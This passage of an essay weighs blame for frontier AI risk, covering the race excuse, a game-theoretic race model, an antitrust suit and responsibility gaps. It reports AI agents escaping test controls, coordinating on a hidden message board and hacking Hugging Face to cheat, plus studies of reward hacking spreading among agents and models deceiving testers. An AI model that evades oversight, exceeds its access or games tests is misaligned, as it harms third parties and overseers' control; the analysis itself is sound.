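| One stops and a safer company (2%) replaces it | 20.2% |
| One stops and a more dangerous company (10%) replaces it | 26.7% |

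A company that stops cuts the risk by about one percentage point, or 10,000 expected deaths, even when another is fairly likely to take its place. A company that says "someone else would probably do it" therefore admits that its exit might save lives. To excuse staying, it would have to claim that someone else would certainly do it, or have a reason to think that the newcomer would be worse.

The 5 per cent figure is invented, and the assumption of independence is doubtful. Developers use similar methods, so a flaw in a shared method could affect all of them. If the five systems would either all fail or all work, the total risk is 5 per cent whether there are five developers or four. One company's exit would then not reduce the risk, even if nobody replaced it. But the company could reduce the risk a great deal by finding the flaw and telling the others.

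If an AI company stopped, rivals could replace some of what it does more easily than the rest. Customers can switch to another chatbot in an afternoon, and rivals can hire the company's staff and rent its data centres. Its discoveries are harder to replace, and if the leader stops, its followers lose both an example to copy and a reason to hurry. Climate researchers who calculated the damage from one oil company assumed that nobody would have pumped more to replace its oil. AI companies tend to assume the opposite, that replacement is complete, and neither assumption is based on measurement.

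Stopping can also reduce the risk even if a rival builds the same system a year later, provided people use the year well. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay by an Anthropic employee speaking only for himself, argues that safety work takes time and that developers may not have enough time at each stage. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks one or two extra years before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk. By that standard, a company with a substantial lead can't claim that stopping would make no difference, though a company with a lead of a few weeks has a better case.

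### A model of the race

The argument treats each company's level of risk as fixed, but a race also changes how careful companies are. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a simple model of this effect in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If the winner chose safety level s, the project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster.

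A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, the team does not care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases the cut makes disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en), so the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

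The other versions give the teams more information. The table applies the formulas in the paper to races where μ is 1.

| What the teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

More teams make a disaster more likely in every row, with one exception. In the first row, the risk rises because a team with a small chance of winning loses little by being reckless, since its recklessness matters only if it wins. The exception occurs when teams know only their own capability, and capability matters much more than cutting corners. Extra teams can then make the race slightly safer, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that had to take risks.

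Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information also increases the danger. In their model, the race is always safest when nobody knows how capable anyone is. When everyone knows, the leading team takes only as many precautions as its lead over the runner-up allows, so a close race is dangerous. This result applies only to knowledge of capability. The model includes no inspector or other means of confirming that a rival is keeping a promise to be careful.

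The model counts against the replacement argument, which holds that stopping prevents nothing because someone else will build the AI. In the model some team always wins, so if one of the five drops out, another is certain to build the AI. But with full enmity and no information, the probability of disaster still falls from 80 to 75 per cent, because the remaining four teams take more care.

In the model, the only harm to a careful team that loses the race is seeing a rival succeed, and how much it cuts corners depends on how much it minds this. In the version without information, teams with no enmity toward each other choose complete safety. Wanting to be first explains why a team takes risks but doesn't excuse it, unless the rival's victory really would be terrible, as American companies say of a victory by China.

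The model is too simple to estimate any real risk. It has a single winner and identical teams, so it cannot represent a company that is inherently more careful than the others. The teams also cannot agree to stop, although Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams that trust one another more could agree to move away from the dangerous equilibrium.

### What the companies say

The companies' account of the race closely follows the first step of the replacement argument. In June 2026, Anthropic said the world would benefit from having the option to slow or pause frontier development (The Irish Times, 2026). It added that a pause by one company would be easier to arrange than a joint pause, but would mainly change who was in the lead and could reduce safety if less cautious developers carried on.

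On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It warned that AI companies might be close to automating their own research, which could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. It also said every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing all frontier development at once, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they did not want a pause but were worried about how the technology was advancing (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

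The many senior signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, quotes figures of 546 signatories from Anthropic (roughly one in ten of its staff), 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, recorded the most common criticism, that the staff were asking the government to stop something they could stop themselves.

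That criticism is unfair to most of the 1,200, who could only resign, but fairer to the people at the top. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, explained his signature by writing that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". "Willing" is the right word. A company that could not stop would fail the condition of control and could not be a culprit, but one that could stop and thinks it would lose too much by stopping has control, so it needs an excuse to escape blame.

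Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described the race as a prisoner's dilemma. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, each company would do better by racing whatever the others did, so it would keep racing even if it knew that its rivals had stopped. The signatories describe a milder situation, which game theorists call an assurance game, where the companies would be glad to stop together but each fears stopping alone. Only a company in an assurance game can truthfully offer the excuse that it would have stopped if the others had. The remedies differ too, because players in an assurance game mainly need reliable evidence that the others have stopped, whereas players in a prisoner's dilemma need someone to punish cheating.

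In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) went further than the July statement and called for an immediate slowdown. His reasons were that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and that in July a group of OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and attacked outside companies. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar group might be able to take over much of the internet. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each frontier company with employee-like access, that companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately but made the rest depend on other people.

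An essay like this makes it much easier to establish the condition of knowledge. If a disaster of the kind Amodei described happened in 2027, nobody could believe that Anthropic had failed to foresee the danger. He also wrote that every frontier company should act as if the July incident had happened to it, which makes it harder for OpenAI's rivals to treat the incident as OpenAI's problem alone. His defence of carrying on therefore has to rest on what Anthropic achieves by being in the race.

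### The claim to make the race safer

Amodei (2026) set out that defence in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November. He argued that a company which built AI carefully could make the total risk lower than if the company did not exist, because other companies would copy its safety methods and compete to match its practices. He calls this a "Race to the Top". His evidence comes largely from recruitment. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

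Someone who makes the replacement argument is offering an excuse, which means admitting that the act was bad but thinking that blame would be unfair. Amodei instead offers a justification, claiming that the act was right all things considered. This stronger claim needs better evidence, because sincerely believing that one is reducing the risk doesn't reduce it.

The evidence would have to show how Anthropic affects its rivals. Suppose a careful company with a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster joins four developers with a 5 per cent chance each. If the four don't change, the total risk rises from 18.5 to 19.4 per cent, because the careful company adds some risk of its own. If its example leads each of them to cut their risk to 4 per cent, the total falls to 15.9 per cent. But if they hurry to keep up with it and their risk rises to 6 per cent each, the total rises to 22.7 per cent. The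 total stays at 18.5 per cent if the careful company brings each rival's risk down to about 4.8 per cent. That is a small improvement, but nobody can measure such risks to within a fraction of a percentage point.

Amodei writes that a race to the top works better when the company is in the lead, but acknowledges that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He thinks Anthropic's record supports the strategy overall, and says the company has often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic leads others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He thinks this is a bad trade-off if even the best safety practices are far from good enough. He also notes Amodei's admission that the strategy still works, though less powerfully, for a company in second place.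 If so, the strategy is a reason to stay near the frontier but does not by itself justify leading the race.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist David Karpf (2026) doubts that the defence should count for much when it comes from an interested party. He accepts that Amodei is sincere and that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But he points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. Karpf also thinks the proposed evaluators would be weak. Banks accept supervisors in their offices because governments require it and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators whom an AI company admits voluntarily would depend on its goodwill, and many would hope to work there. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose the fraud at its client Enron.

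Karpf's argument is a good reason to distrust Anthropic's assessment of itself, but not a reason to think the assessment is false. The share sale is also an imperfect test, because delaying it would not directly have slowed the training of any model. His point about enforcement is stronger. A race to the top relies on competitors copying good practices when it suits them, and the practices that matter most in a dangerous moment are those that make a company lose its lead.

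Each frontier company can say that its exit would leave the field to less safe companies. But they can't all be safer than average, so a typical replacement for at least one of them would be safer.

### The lawsuit over slowing down together

If no company can safely slow down alone, the natural answer is to slow down together. *An easy coordination problem* asks why the heads of four leading companies, who all describe the danger as huge and the race as irresistible, do not talk to one another and agree to pause. One reason is that American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argued that joint testing and shared information could reduce catastrophic risk, but that fear of antitrust action might deter companies even from plainly beneficial cooperation. After Anthropic raised the idea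 of a coordinated pause in June 2026, Felstead (2026) warned that the law might prevent one.

On 12 September, the day Amodei published his first essay, the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the co-founder of Google DeepMind publicly said they broadly agreed. Six days later, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in a federal court in northern California on behalf of all such subscribers. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the plaintiffs allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make the subscriptions less valuable. They treat the July statement as a sign that the coordination had begun earlier.

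The plaintiffs do not object to a company deciding on its own to slow down for safety. They call it illegal for companies to take the "shortcut" of agreeing to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) adds that they do not oppose companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Their view is close to the reverse of the replacement argument. They think each company can be careful by itself, that competition will encourage it to be, and that an agreement would let all of them avoid answering for their own conduct.

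To win, the plaintiffs will have to prove that the companies had an agreement. Antitrust law lets competitors do similar things if each decides independently, and four executives praising an essay may only have been expressing opinions. If a court does find an agreement, the companies may not be able to defend it on grounds of safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court rejected this defence. The AI case appears to be at an early stage, and there seemed to be no reports of a ruling by early December 2026.

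Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety. He is unlikely to get it soon. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption, and President Trump rejected the calls for regulation. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company did not need to wait for an exemption or a law to start providing more confidence about safety.

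Altman's remark makes it harder for the companies to blame antitrust law for everything they haven't done. The law may well excuse them for not signing a private agreement to slow down. But American courts generally protect competitors who jointly ask the government for a new rule, even one that would limit competition, and no antitrust law requires a company to train its next model this year. An earlier proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, described four ways for developers to stop when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. One was an agreement of the kind the plaintiffs object to. Two others need no private agreement. In one, each developer pauses voluntarily under public pressure, and in the other, the law requires it to pause.

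### Companies that held back alone

The companies' recent conduct is some evidence that they can hold back on their own. Altman said the July incident forced OpenAI to pause its training. In late September, Fortune reported that OpenAI's agents had again escaped from a secure environment and that the company was pausing training for a second time.

Two days after that report, OpenAI also gave up a product, confirming that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model fell short on safety. In tests, it had reportedly tried to deceive researchers and done things outside its assigned tasks (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). OpenAI had expected the model to be a major improvement on its predecessor,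 especially at working without human help, so the decision had a commercial cost. Anthropic also delayed training, as Lotz (2026) reported in November in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

These cases disprove the strongest version of the excuse, that competition leaves a company no choice, because OpenAI had a choice in September and made it. They do not show that a company could stop for long. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so its customers waited only weeks. In each of OpenAI's cases, the company was also dealing with a fault in its own systems that it had commercial reasons to fix anyway. If a model had passed its tests, a company might find it much harder to hold it back only because the whole industry was moving too fast.

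Holding back a product also improves safety less than it seems to. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face in July was a research prototype that OpenAI had never meant to release. A company can cancel a launch and keep using the model internally, perhaps to build the next one.

Delays imposed by governments are a better test of how much waiting sets a company back. In the two months before the July statement, American export controls forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. In September, Karpf still described Anthropic as winning the race. One example can't establish how long a leader could safely stop, but a company can evidently be delayed for a few weeks without losing its place.

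### When the race is an excuse

The race fully excuses a company only in a narrow range of cases. A rival that is no safer must be ready to take the company's place almost at once, and the company must have good evidence of this. Its exit must also leave the other companies no more careful than before, which the race model gives some reason to doubt. Finally, the company must not have helped create the pressure it complains of, for instance by telling investors that whoever builds the system first will dominate the economy. A small firm that follows the leaders at a distance might meet these conditions, but a company that the others are trying to catch would find it very hard to do so.

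A good excuse for taking part in the race does not excuse a company for being careless. If one of the five developers in the earlier example, each with a 5 per cent risk, skips a series of safety tests and doubles its own risk to 10 per cent, the total rises from 22.6 to 26.7 per cent, although no company has entered or left the race. The careless company could have prevented that increase by running the tests. If it argues that the tests would have let a more dangerous rival get ahead, it has to show that the rival's lead would have added more than four percentage points to the total risk.

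In most cases the race probably reduces blame without removing it. A company that faces real losses, has credible rivals and takes more care than they do is less culpable than one that would have behaved the same way without competition. Courts and ordinary people routinely treat such pressure as mitigation. A lorry driver who speeds because his employer threatens to sack him is still responsible for the crash, though many people would blame the employer more.

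A company that defends itself by saying it would stop if the others did also has a duty to act as if that were true. Dean Ball, who signed the July statement as OpenAI's head of strategic futures, accepted something similar when he wrote that it would be negligent not to have a plan for slowing down. Such a company can support a legal limit on the whole industry, help develop ways to check who is training what, and let outsiders verify its own conduct first.

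A company can also say in advance which rivals would have to stop, and for how long, before it would stop too. Amodei has written that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely, but that promise depends on Anthropic's own opinion of the technology. Outsiders could more easily check a promise that depended on what named rivals did, although the lawsuit gives companies a reason to make such a promise to a legislature rather than to each other. A company that calls for a common limit in public and lobbies against it in private has shown that it would not have stopped with the others, so it can no longer use the race as an excuse.

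## Who answers when an AI system acts on its own?

The race defence concerns a company's decision to build a system. Even a company that admits it made that decision freely can deny that anyone chose what the system did next. Suppose an AI agent wipes a hospital's records, although its maker trained it to be careful and the hospital only asked it to tidy up. The maker and the hospital can both say that the act was not theirs. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for a harm done by an autonomous system for which, they argue, no human can fairly be blamed. If such gaps are common, campaigners may lack a culprit even when only one company was involved.

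### The argument for a gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). His argument has four steps.

1. We can fairly blame people for what a machine does only if they knew enough about how it would behave and had enough control over it.
2. A machine that learns can change its behaviour after it leaves the factory, so its maker can't fully predict or control it.
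3. Its operator can't either, because the machine has worked out its own rules, often in a form that nobody can read.
4. So when it does harm that neither of them could foresee or prevent, we can't fairly blame either of them.

Krook (2026) explains in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that Matthias thought society would have to choose between banning such machines and accepting harms that nobody is responsible for.

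Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). In his example, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have shown they want to surrender. A human pilot who did this could face trial for a war crime. Sparrow considers blaming the programmers, but they may have warned the army about the risk, and they could not predict the choices of a truly autonomous system. The commander sent the aircraft into battle, but the aircraft picked the target itself. Nobody can punish the aircraft, because it can't suffer. Sparrow believes a war can be just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it, so he concludes that armies should not use such weapons.

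Most critics dispute the step that both arguments share, from a lack of control over one particular act to a lack of responsibility for the harm.

### Why many philosophers doubt the gap

Johannes Himmelreich argues in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019) that the commander does have control, because people may die if he gives the order but won't if he withholds it. He can be responsible for the deaths without having chosen each target. Similarly, someone who lets a tiger loose in a shopping street can't predict whom it will bite, but few people would accept that as an excuse. By the same reasoning, a developer who runs a system knowing that it may do something dangerous is responsible for taking that risk.

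Sometimes a risk is small, worth taking and well guarded against, so nobody does anything wrong by taking it and nobody is to blame if harm follows. In *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022), Peter Königs asks why such a responsibility gap should worry us. He challenges people who believe in these gaps to say more precisely when they occur, and he rejects two common reasons for fearing them, which concern their consequences and the rules of war.

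In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denies that there is a gap, because holding someone responsible can take several forms. We can, for instance, demand an explanation from the makers or correct the machine itself. This helps victims, but it relies on a broader idea of responsibility than Matthias had in mind, in which a company can owe people an explanation without being a culprit.

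John Danaher accepts that responsibility gaps exist and thinks some are worth having. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) concerns tragic choices, in which every option leaves a moral stain, such as deciding which of two dying patients gets the only ventilator. Letting a machine decide could spare a doctor some of the guilt, though Danaher grants that this has drawbacks. His argument does little to excuse a company that skipped a safety check, because that is not a tragic choice.

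If these critics are right, a gap remains only when everyone took reasonable care and nobody could have foreseen that kind of harm. Such cases were easier to imagine in 2004, because developers now know that AI agents do unexpected things and can foresee that this unpredictability is dangerous.

AI agents increase the number of people involved. Krook imagines a user who gives an agent a lawful goal, which the agent then pursues by committing a crime. It hires people through online job platforms, and they may not know what they are helping with. The law doesn't treat software as capable of criminal intent, so it could be that no one is guilty of the crime. Krook also discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a companion chatbot that he planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II. The chatbot encouraged him. The judge thought this was part of the reason he went ahead, but did not consider whether the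 chatbot's maker was liable.

Krook would make developers strictly liable for some public harms, so they would have to pay even if they had not been careless. This would help victims, but like the rule in the German case against RWE, it could hold a defendant liable who was not to blame.

### What OpenAI knew in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Agents taking the test got around the controls that kept them off the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for ways to cheat. OpenAI had not asked for this. The attack did not improve the agents' scores. They already had the answers they needed, but wrongly believed that the scoring program would check how they had found them.

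The damage was limited. The agents obtained some private data, and OpenAI found no effect on its own customers. But the incident is the best real test of the responsibility gap so far, because the system acted on its own. "There was no human in the loop, it was not intended," said Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI testing company Apollo Research, in Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026).

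OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the most detailed account of what the company's staff knew, and the table follows it.

| Date | What happened | What people at OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents, which it is not supposed to contact. | Apparently nothing. |
| Late May | Agents exchange messages and reach the internet, both without permission. | One internal team sees instances of both. |
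| 4–5 July | Heavy activity by the agents brings down an internal service. | The security team investigates and makes repairs. The leaders in charge do not know that agents have been sharing messages. |
| 7–8 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests, and agents set up a new message board. | Nothing. The monitors that read agents' reasoning are not running on these tests. |
| 11–13 July | Hundreds of agents attack Hugging Face. | Nothing. |
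| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an attack by an unknown AI agent. | Nobody has made the connection. |
| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and a day later to the link with Hugging Face. | The security team knows, and the company tells Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible. | |

OpenAI was already monitoring many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents. It says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI was running that system after the incident, so the July version might have done worse.

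For days, Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it but didn't know whose agent it was. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, pointed out that the public learned of the incident only because Hugging Face and the company whose agent it was both chose to disclose it (Toner's *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, 2026). No American policy on frontier AI required them to. A campaign can accuse only an actor it can identify, and in this case identifying the company depended on the company coming forward.

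### OpenAI and the five conditions

OpenAI's acts are easy to identify. It ran the tests without its usual monitors and with weaker safeguards than its products have, and it resumed them after the trouble on 5 July.

OpenAI's contribution is also clear, since the attack would not have happened without the tests. Others contributed too. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some of the 198 were impossible, which the test's designers had not intended. Hugging Face's security also had weaknesses. Neither the impossible tasks nor the weak security cancels OpenAI's contribution.

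OpenAI could most plausibly contest the knowledge condition, because nobody there seems to have expected hundreds of agents to organise an attack on another company. But it had plenty of warning of a less dramatic incident. Toner called it an open secret among developers that such an incident was coming. An OpenAI employee told Time that "related incidents have been happening for a while", and that the company did not monitor its test systems by default (Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, 2026). Given these warnings and the sightings in May, it is fair to say that OpenAI should have known its agents might escape, even if it could not have predicted the scale of what they did.

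Toner added that the best scientists still don't know how to prevent such incidents, which seems to count in OpenAI's favor on the condition of control. Nobody was steering the agents once the tests began, but OpenAI decided when to run the tests and how closely to watch them, and it began stopping them the day the alert came. Zack Korman, whose company sells software for overseeing agents, told Booth that it was "irresponsible" not to watch a hacking test carefully. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to audit systems in nuclear plants, said those plants often physically cut dangerous systems off from the internet.

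OpenAI has a partial excuse. It deliberately switched off the safeguards that make its models refuse to hack because the test was meant to measure the most they could do, and companies need such tests to find out how dangerous a model is. But this did not justify leaving out a monitor, which can watch an agent without making it less capable. Justin Cappos, a computer scientist at New York University, blamed competition, which he thinks gives companies little incentive to adopt safety controls unilaterally (NYU's *What Went Wrong*). Competition may explain why OpenAI was in a hurry, but it is a weak excuse for not using a tool the company already had.

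OpenAI therefore comes close to being a culprit in the full sense, through carelessness rather than malice. Perhaps no employee meets all five conditions, even though the company does. This is the problem of many hands inside a single company. On OpenAI's account, the team that saw the signs in May did not lead the response in July, and the people who led it did not know what the team had seen.

The agents are another possible culprit. Some of them reasoned that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on, while others refused to take part. One wrote that the behaviour on the message board was "clearly unethical". We would blame a person who reasoned like this and then went ahead. Philosophers have not settled whether a model can deserve blame, but a campaign has no use for a culprit it can't shame or fine. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model, which is closer to Tigard's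 idea of correcting a machine than to punishment.

### Four descriptions of one attack

In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that a combination of its models had driven the incident and that they had been "hyperfocused" on solving the test. By August it also admitted to "weaknesses" in how it had handled early warnings and wrote that the incident "should never have occurred". Mowshowitz still complained, in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, that OpenAI had reflected too little on its decisions and safety culture.

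Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, was in the best position to accuse OpenAI, and his company had reported the attack to the police before learning who was behind it. But he said that "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). Hardly anyone had alleged malice, and his remark left open whether OpenAI had been careless. He did not sue, but he asked OpenAI to publish full records of what the agents had done and to give $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence. Constantin (2026) reported in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* that OpenAI had agreed to neither request by 27 July. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a law on AI safety, called the incident a "crime".

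METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is largely about what the agents did. About 1,200 of them used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack. One agent assigned work to many of the others. Greenblatt (2026) states in a summary with the same title that the agreement with OpenAI did not cover the company's safeguards or the quality of its response. Most of the evidence about the people involved therefore comes from OpenAI itself. METR also acknowledged that it depends on good relations with AI companies and that this had influenced some drafting decisions, though it stood by its conclusions.

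Many journalists presented the AI as the main actor. The Associated Press headline was "OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue" (O'Brien, 2026). CBS News reported that a model "went rogue" and had acted "on its own" (CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI*, 2026). A letter from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, *When guardrails go wrong*, gave OpenAI's researchers a role, saying they had "accidentally allowed" their agent to attack. The technology newsletter Platformer argued that both descriptions were right, since a company can be responsible for a model it doesn't fully control (Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*).

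In *The Conscience Fallacy*, Singhal (2026) objects to the word "rogue" because people wrote the rules that a rogue model breaks, supplied its data and ranked its answers during training. Singhal borrows the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone", named after the part of a car that absorbs a crash. Elish used it to describe how a human operator can end up taking the blame for an automated system that he barely controlled. In Singhal's view the roles have reversed, and the machine now absorbs blame that belongs to people.

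Tracing a model's behaviour to everyone who shaped it could spread the blame so widely that nobody feels responsible. Singhal partly avoids this by holding people accountable according to their knowledge, authority and ability to intervene. By that standard, OpenAI is accountable and the millions of people whose writing the model learned from are not.

Amodei did not treat the incident as one company's failure. He wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. In April, Anthropic had disclosed that its model Mythos had gained access it was not supposed to have. A researcher found out when the model emailed them during lunch in a park. METR had documented dozens of other incidents at the major companies (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*).

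Amodei's warning is sensible advice on prevention, because punishing OpenAI alone would leave the same danger at its rivals. But it does not make OpenAI less to blame. If anything, OpenAI is more to blame, because a string of similar incidents had made this one easier to foresee. Amodei passed up an easy chance to criticise a competitor, although his warning supported the industry-wide slowdown he was proposing. A lawsuit against several frontier companies has since cited the incident.

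### Is emergent behaviour nobody's doing?

OpenAI's engineers did not program the agents to form a group and attack another company. Behaviour is emergent when it arises from the interaction of many parts and nobody built it into any of them. A company might argue that emergent behaviour is nobody's doing.

Sumer Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (November 2026) provides the best evidence for this argument. Vaid studied reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating, in 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 per cent cheated after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to stop them, and they went on cheating in new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared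 with 2 per cent of the others.

A developer that tested each of these agents alone would have seen little wrong and could sincerely have believed they were honest. In a similar case in July, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on the message board.

The security start-up Gray Swan has evidence on the other side. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, tested different companies' models on the same 25 scenarios and counted how often the models cheated.

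| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The worst model cheated nearly 80 times as often as the best, which suggests that cheating is not simply an unavoidable result of advanced AI. But the figures don't rank the companies by how careful they are, since Google made both the third model and the last. Stronger models may also cheat less because they can solve more tasks honestly, and models may behave better when they detect signs of a test than they do in ordinary use. Even so, a company can measure how often its model cheats before it decides whether to release the model.

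Vaid's results and Gray Swan's are compatible, because cheating can spread among agents without anyone designing it to, and how readily a model cheats can still depend on how its developer trained it. OpenAI's investigation supports this. Attempts to cheat by probing off-limits systems became more common during a training run behind the main model, and the training then reinforced them. After the incident, OpenAI also repeated the hacking test with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, and found that the models could become more than 100 times less likely to compromise its infrastructure.

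People's choices therefore produced the July attack, even though nobody intended it. Ignorance will also be a weaker excuse next time, because developers have now been warned that testing agents only one at a time can miss the problem.

### Whom people blame

A campaign also has to consider whom the public will blame, whatever philosophers decide. Markus Kneer and Markus Christen asked people in the United States, Japan and Germany about a version of Sparrow's war crime (*Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, 2024). Participants were quite willing to hold the machine morally responsible, and they partly excused the humans who worked with it. So even if there is a gap in responsibility, people may still blame the machine.

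People don't always escape blame when an AI system causes harm. Gabriel Lima, Nina Grgić-Hlača and Meeyoung Cha ran three studies of such cases with 1,153 participants for *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023). When participants considered the harm more serious or unfair, they blamed the designers and users more, but this made little or no difference to how much they blamed the machine. For *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues had participants read about a car that killed a pedestrian while a human and a machine shared the driving. If only one of them had made a mistake, participants mostly blamed that one. If both had, participants blamed the machine less than the human.

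Yochanan Bigman, Kurt Gray and colleagues report eight studies in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (2023). Participants read about a company whose hiring discriminated by gender. They were less outraged, and less inclined to hold the company responsible, when an algorithm had made the decisions than when a person had, apparently because they did not think the algorithm was prejudiced. That may not apply to an AI agent that appears to scheme, since it seems to have motives of its own.

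None of these experiments tested the word "rogue". The closest evidence concerns language that makes AI sound like a person. Ziv Epstein and colleagues, in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020), described the same art-making system to some participants as a tool and to others as an agent. Participants given the agent description assigned less responsibility to the artist who used the system and more to the technologists who developed it. In July, OpenAI was both the user and the developer, so talk of rogue agents might have reduced its blame as user while increasing its blame as developer.

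Minjoo Joo's *It's the AI's Fault, Not Mine* (2024) suggests that how much people blame a company also depends on how they are asked. In three studies, people who saw more of a human-like mind in an AI system blamed it more. They blamed the company less when they had to divide a fixed amount of blame, but not when they rated each party separately. Campaigners who ask whether the AI or the company was at fault may therefore be helping the company. They would probably do better to ask only what the company should have done.

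## Blaming the frontier companies

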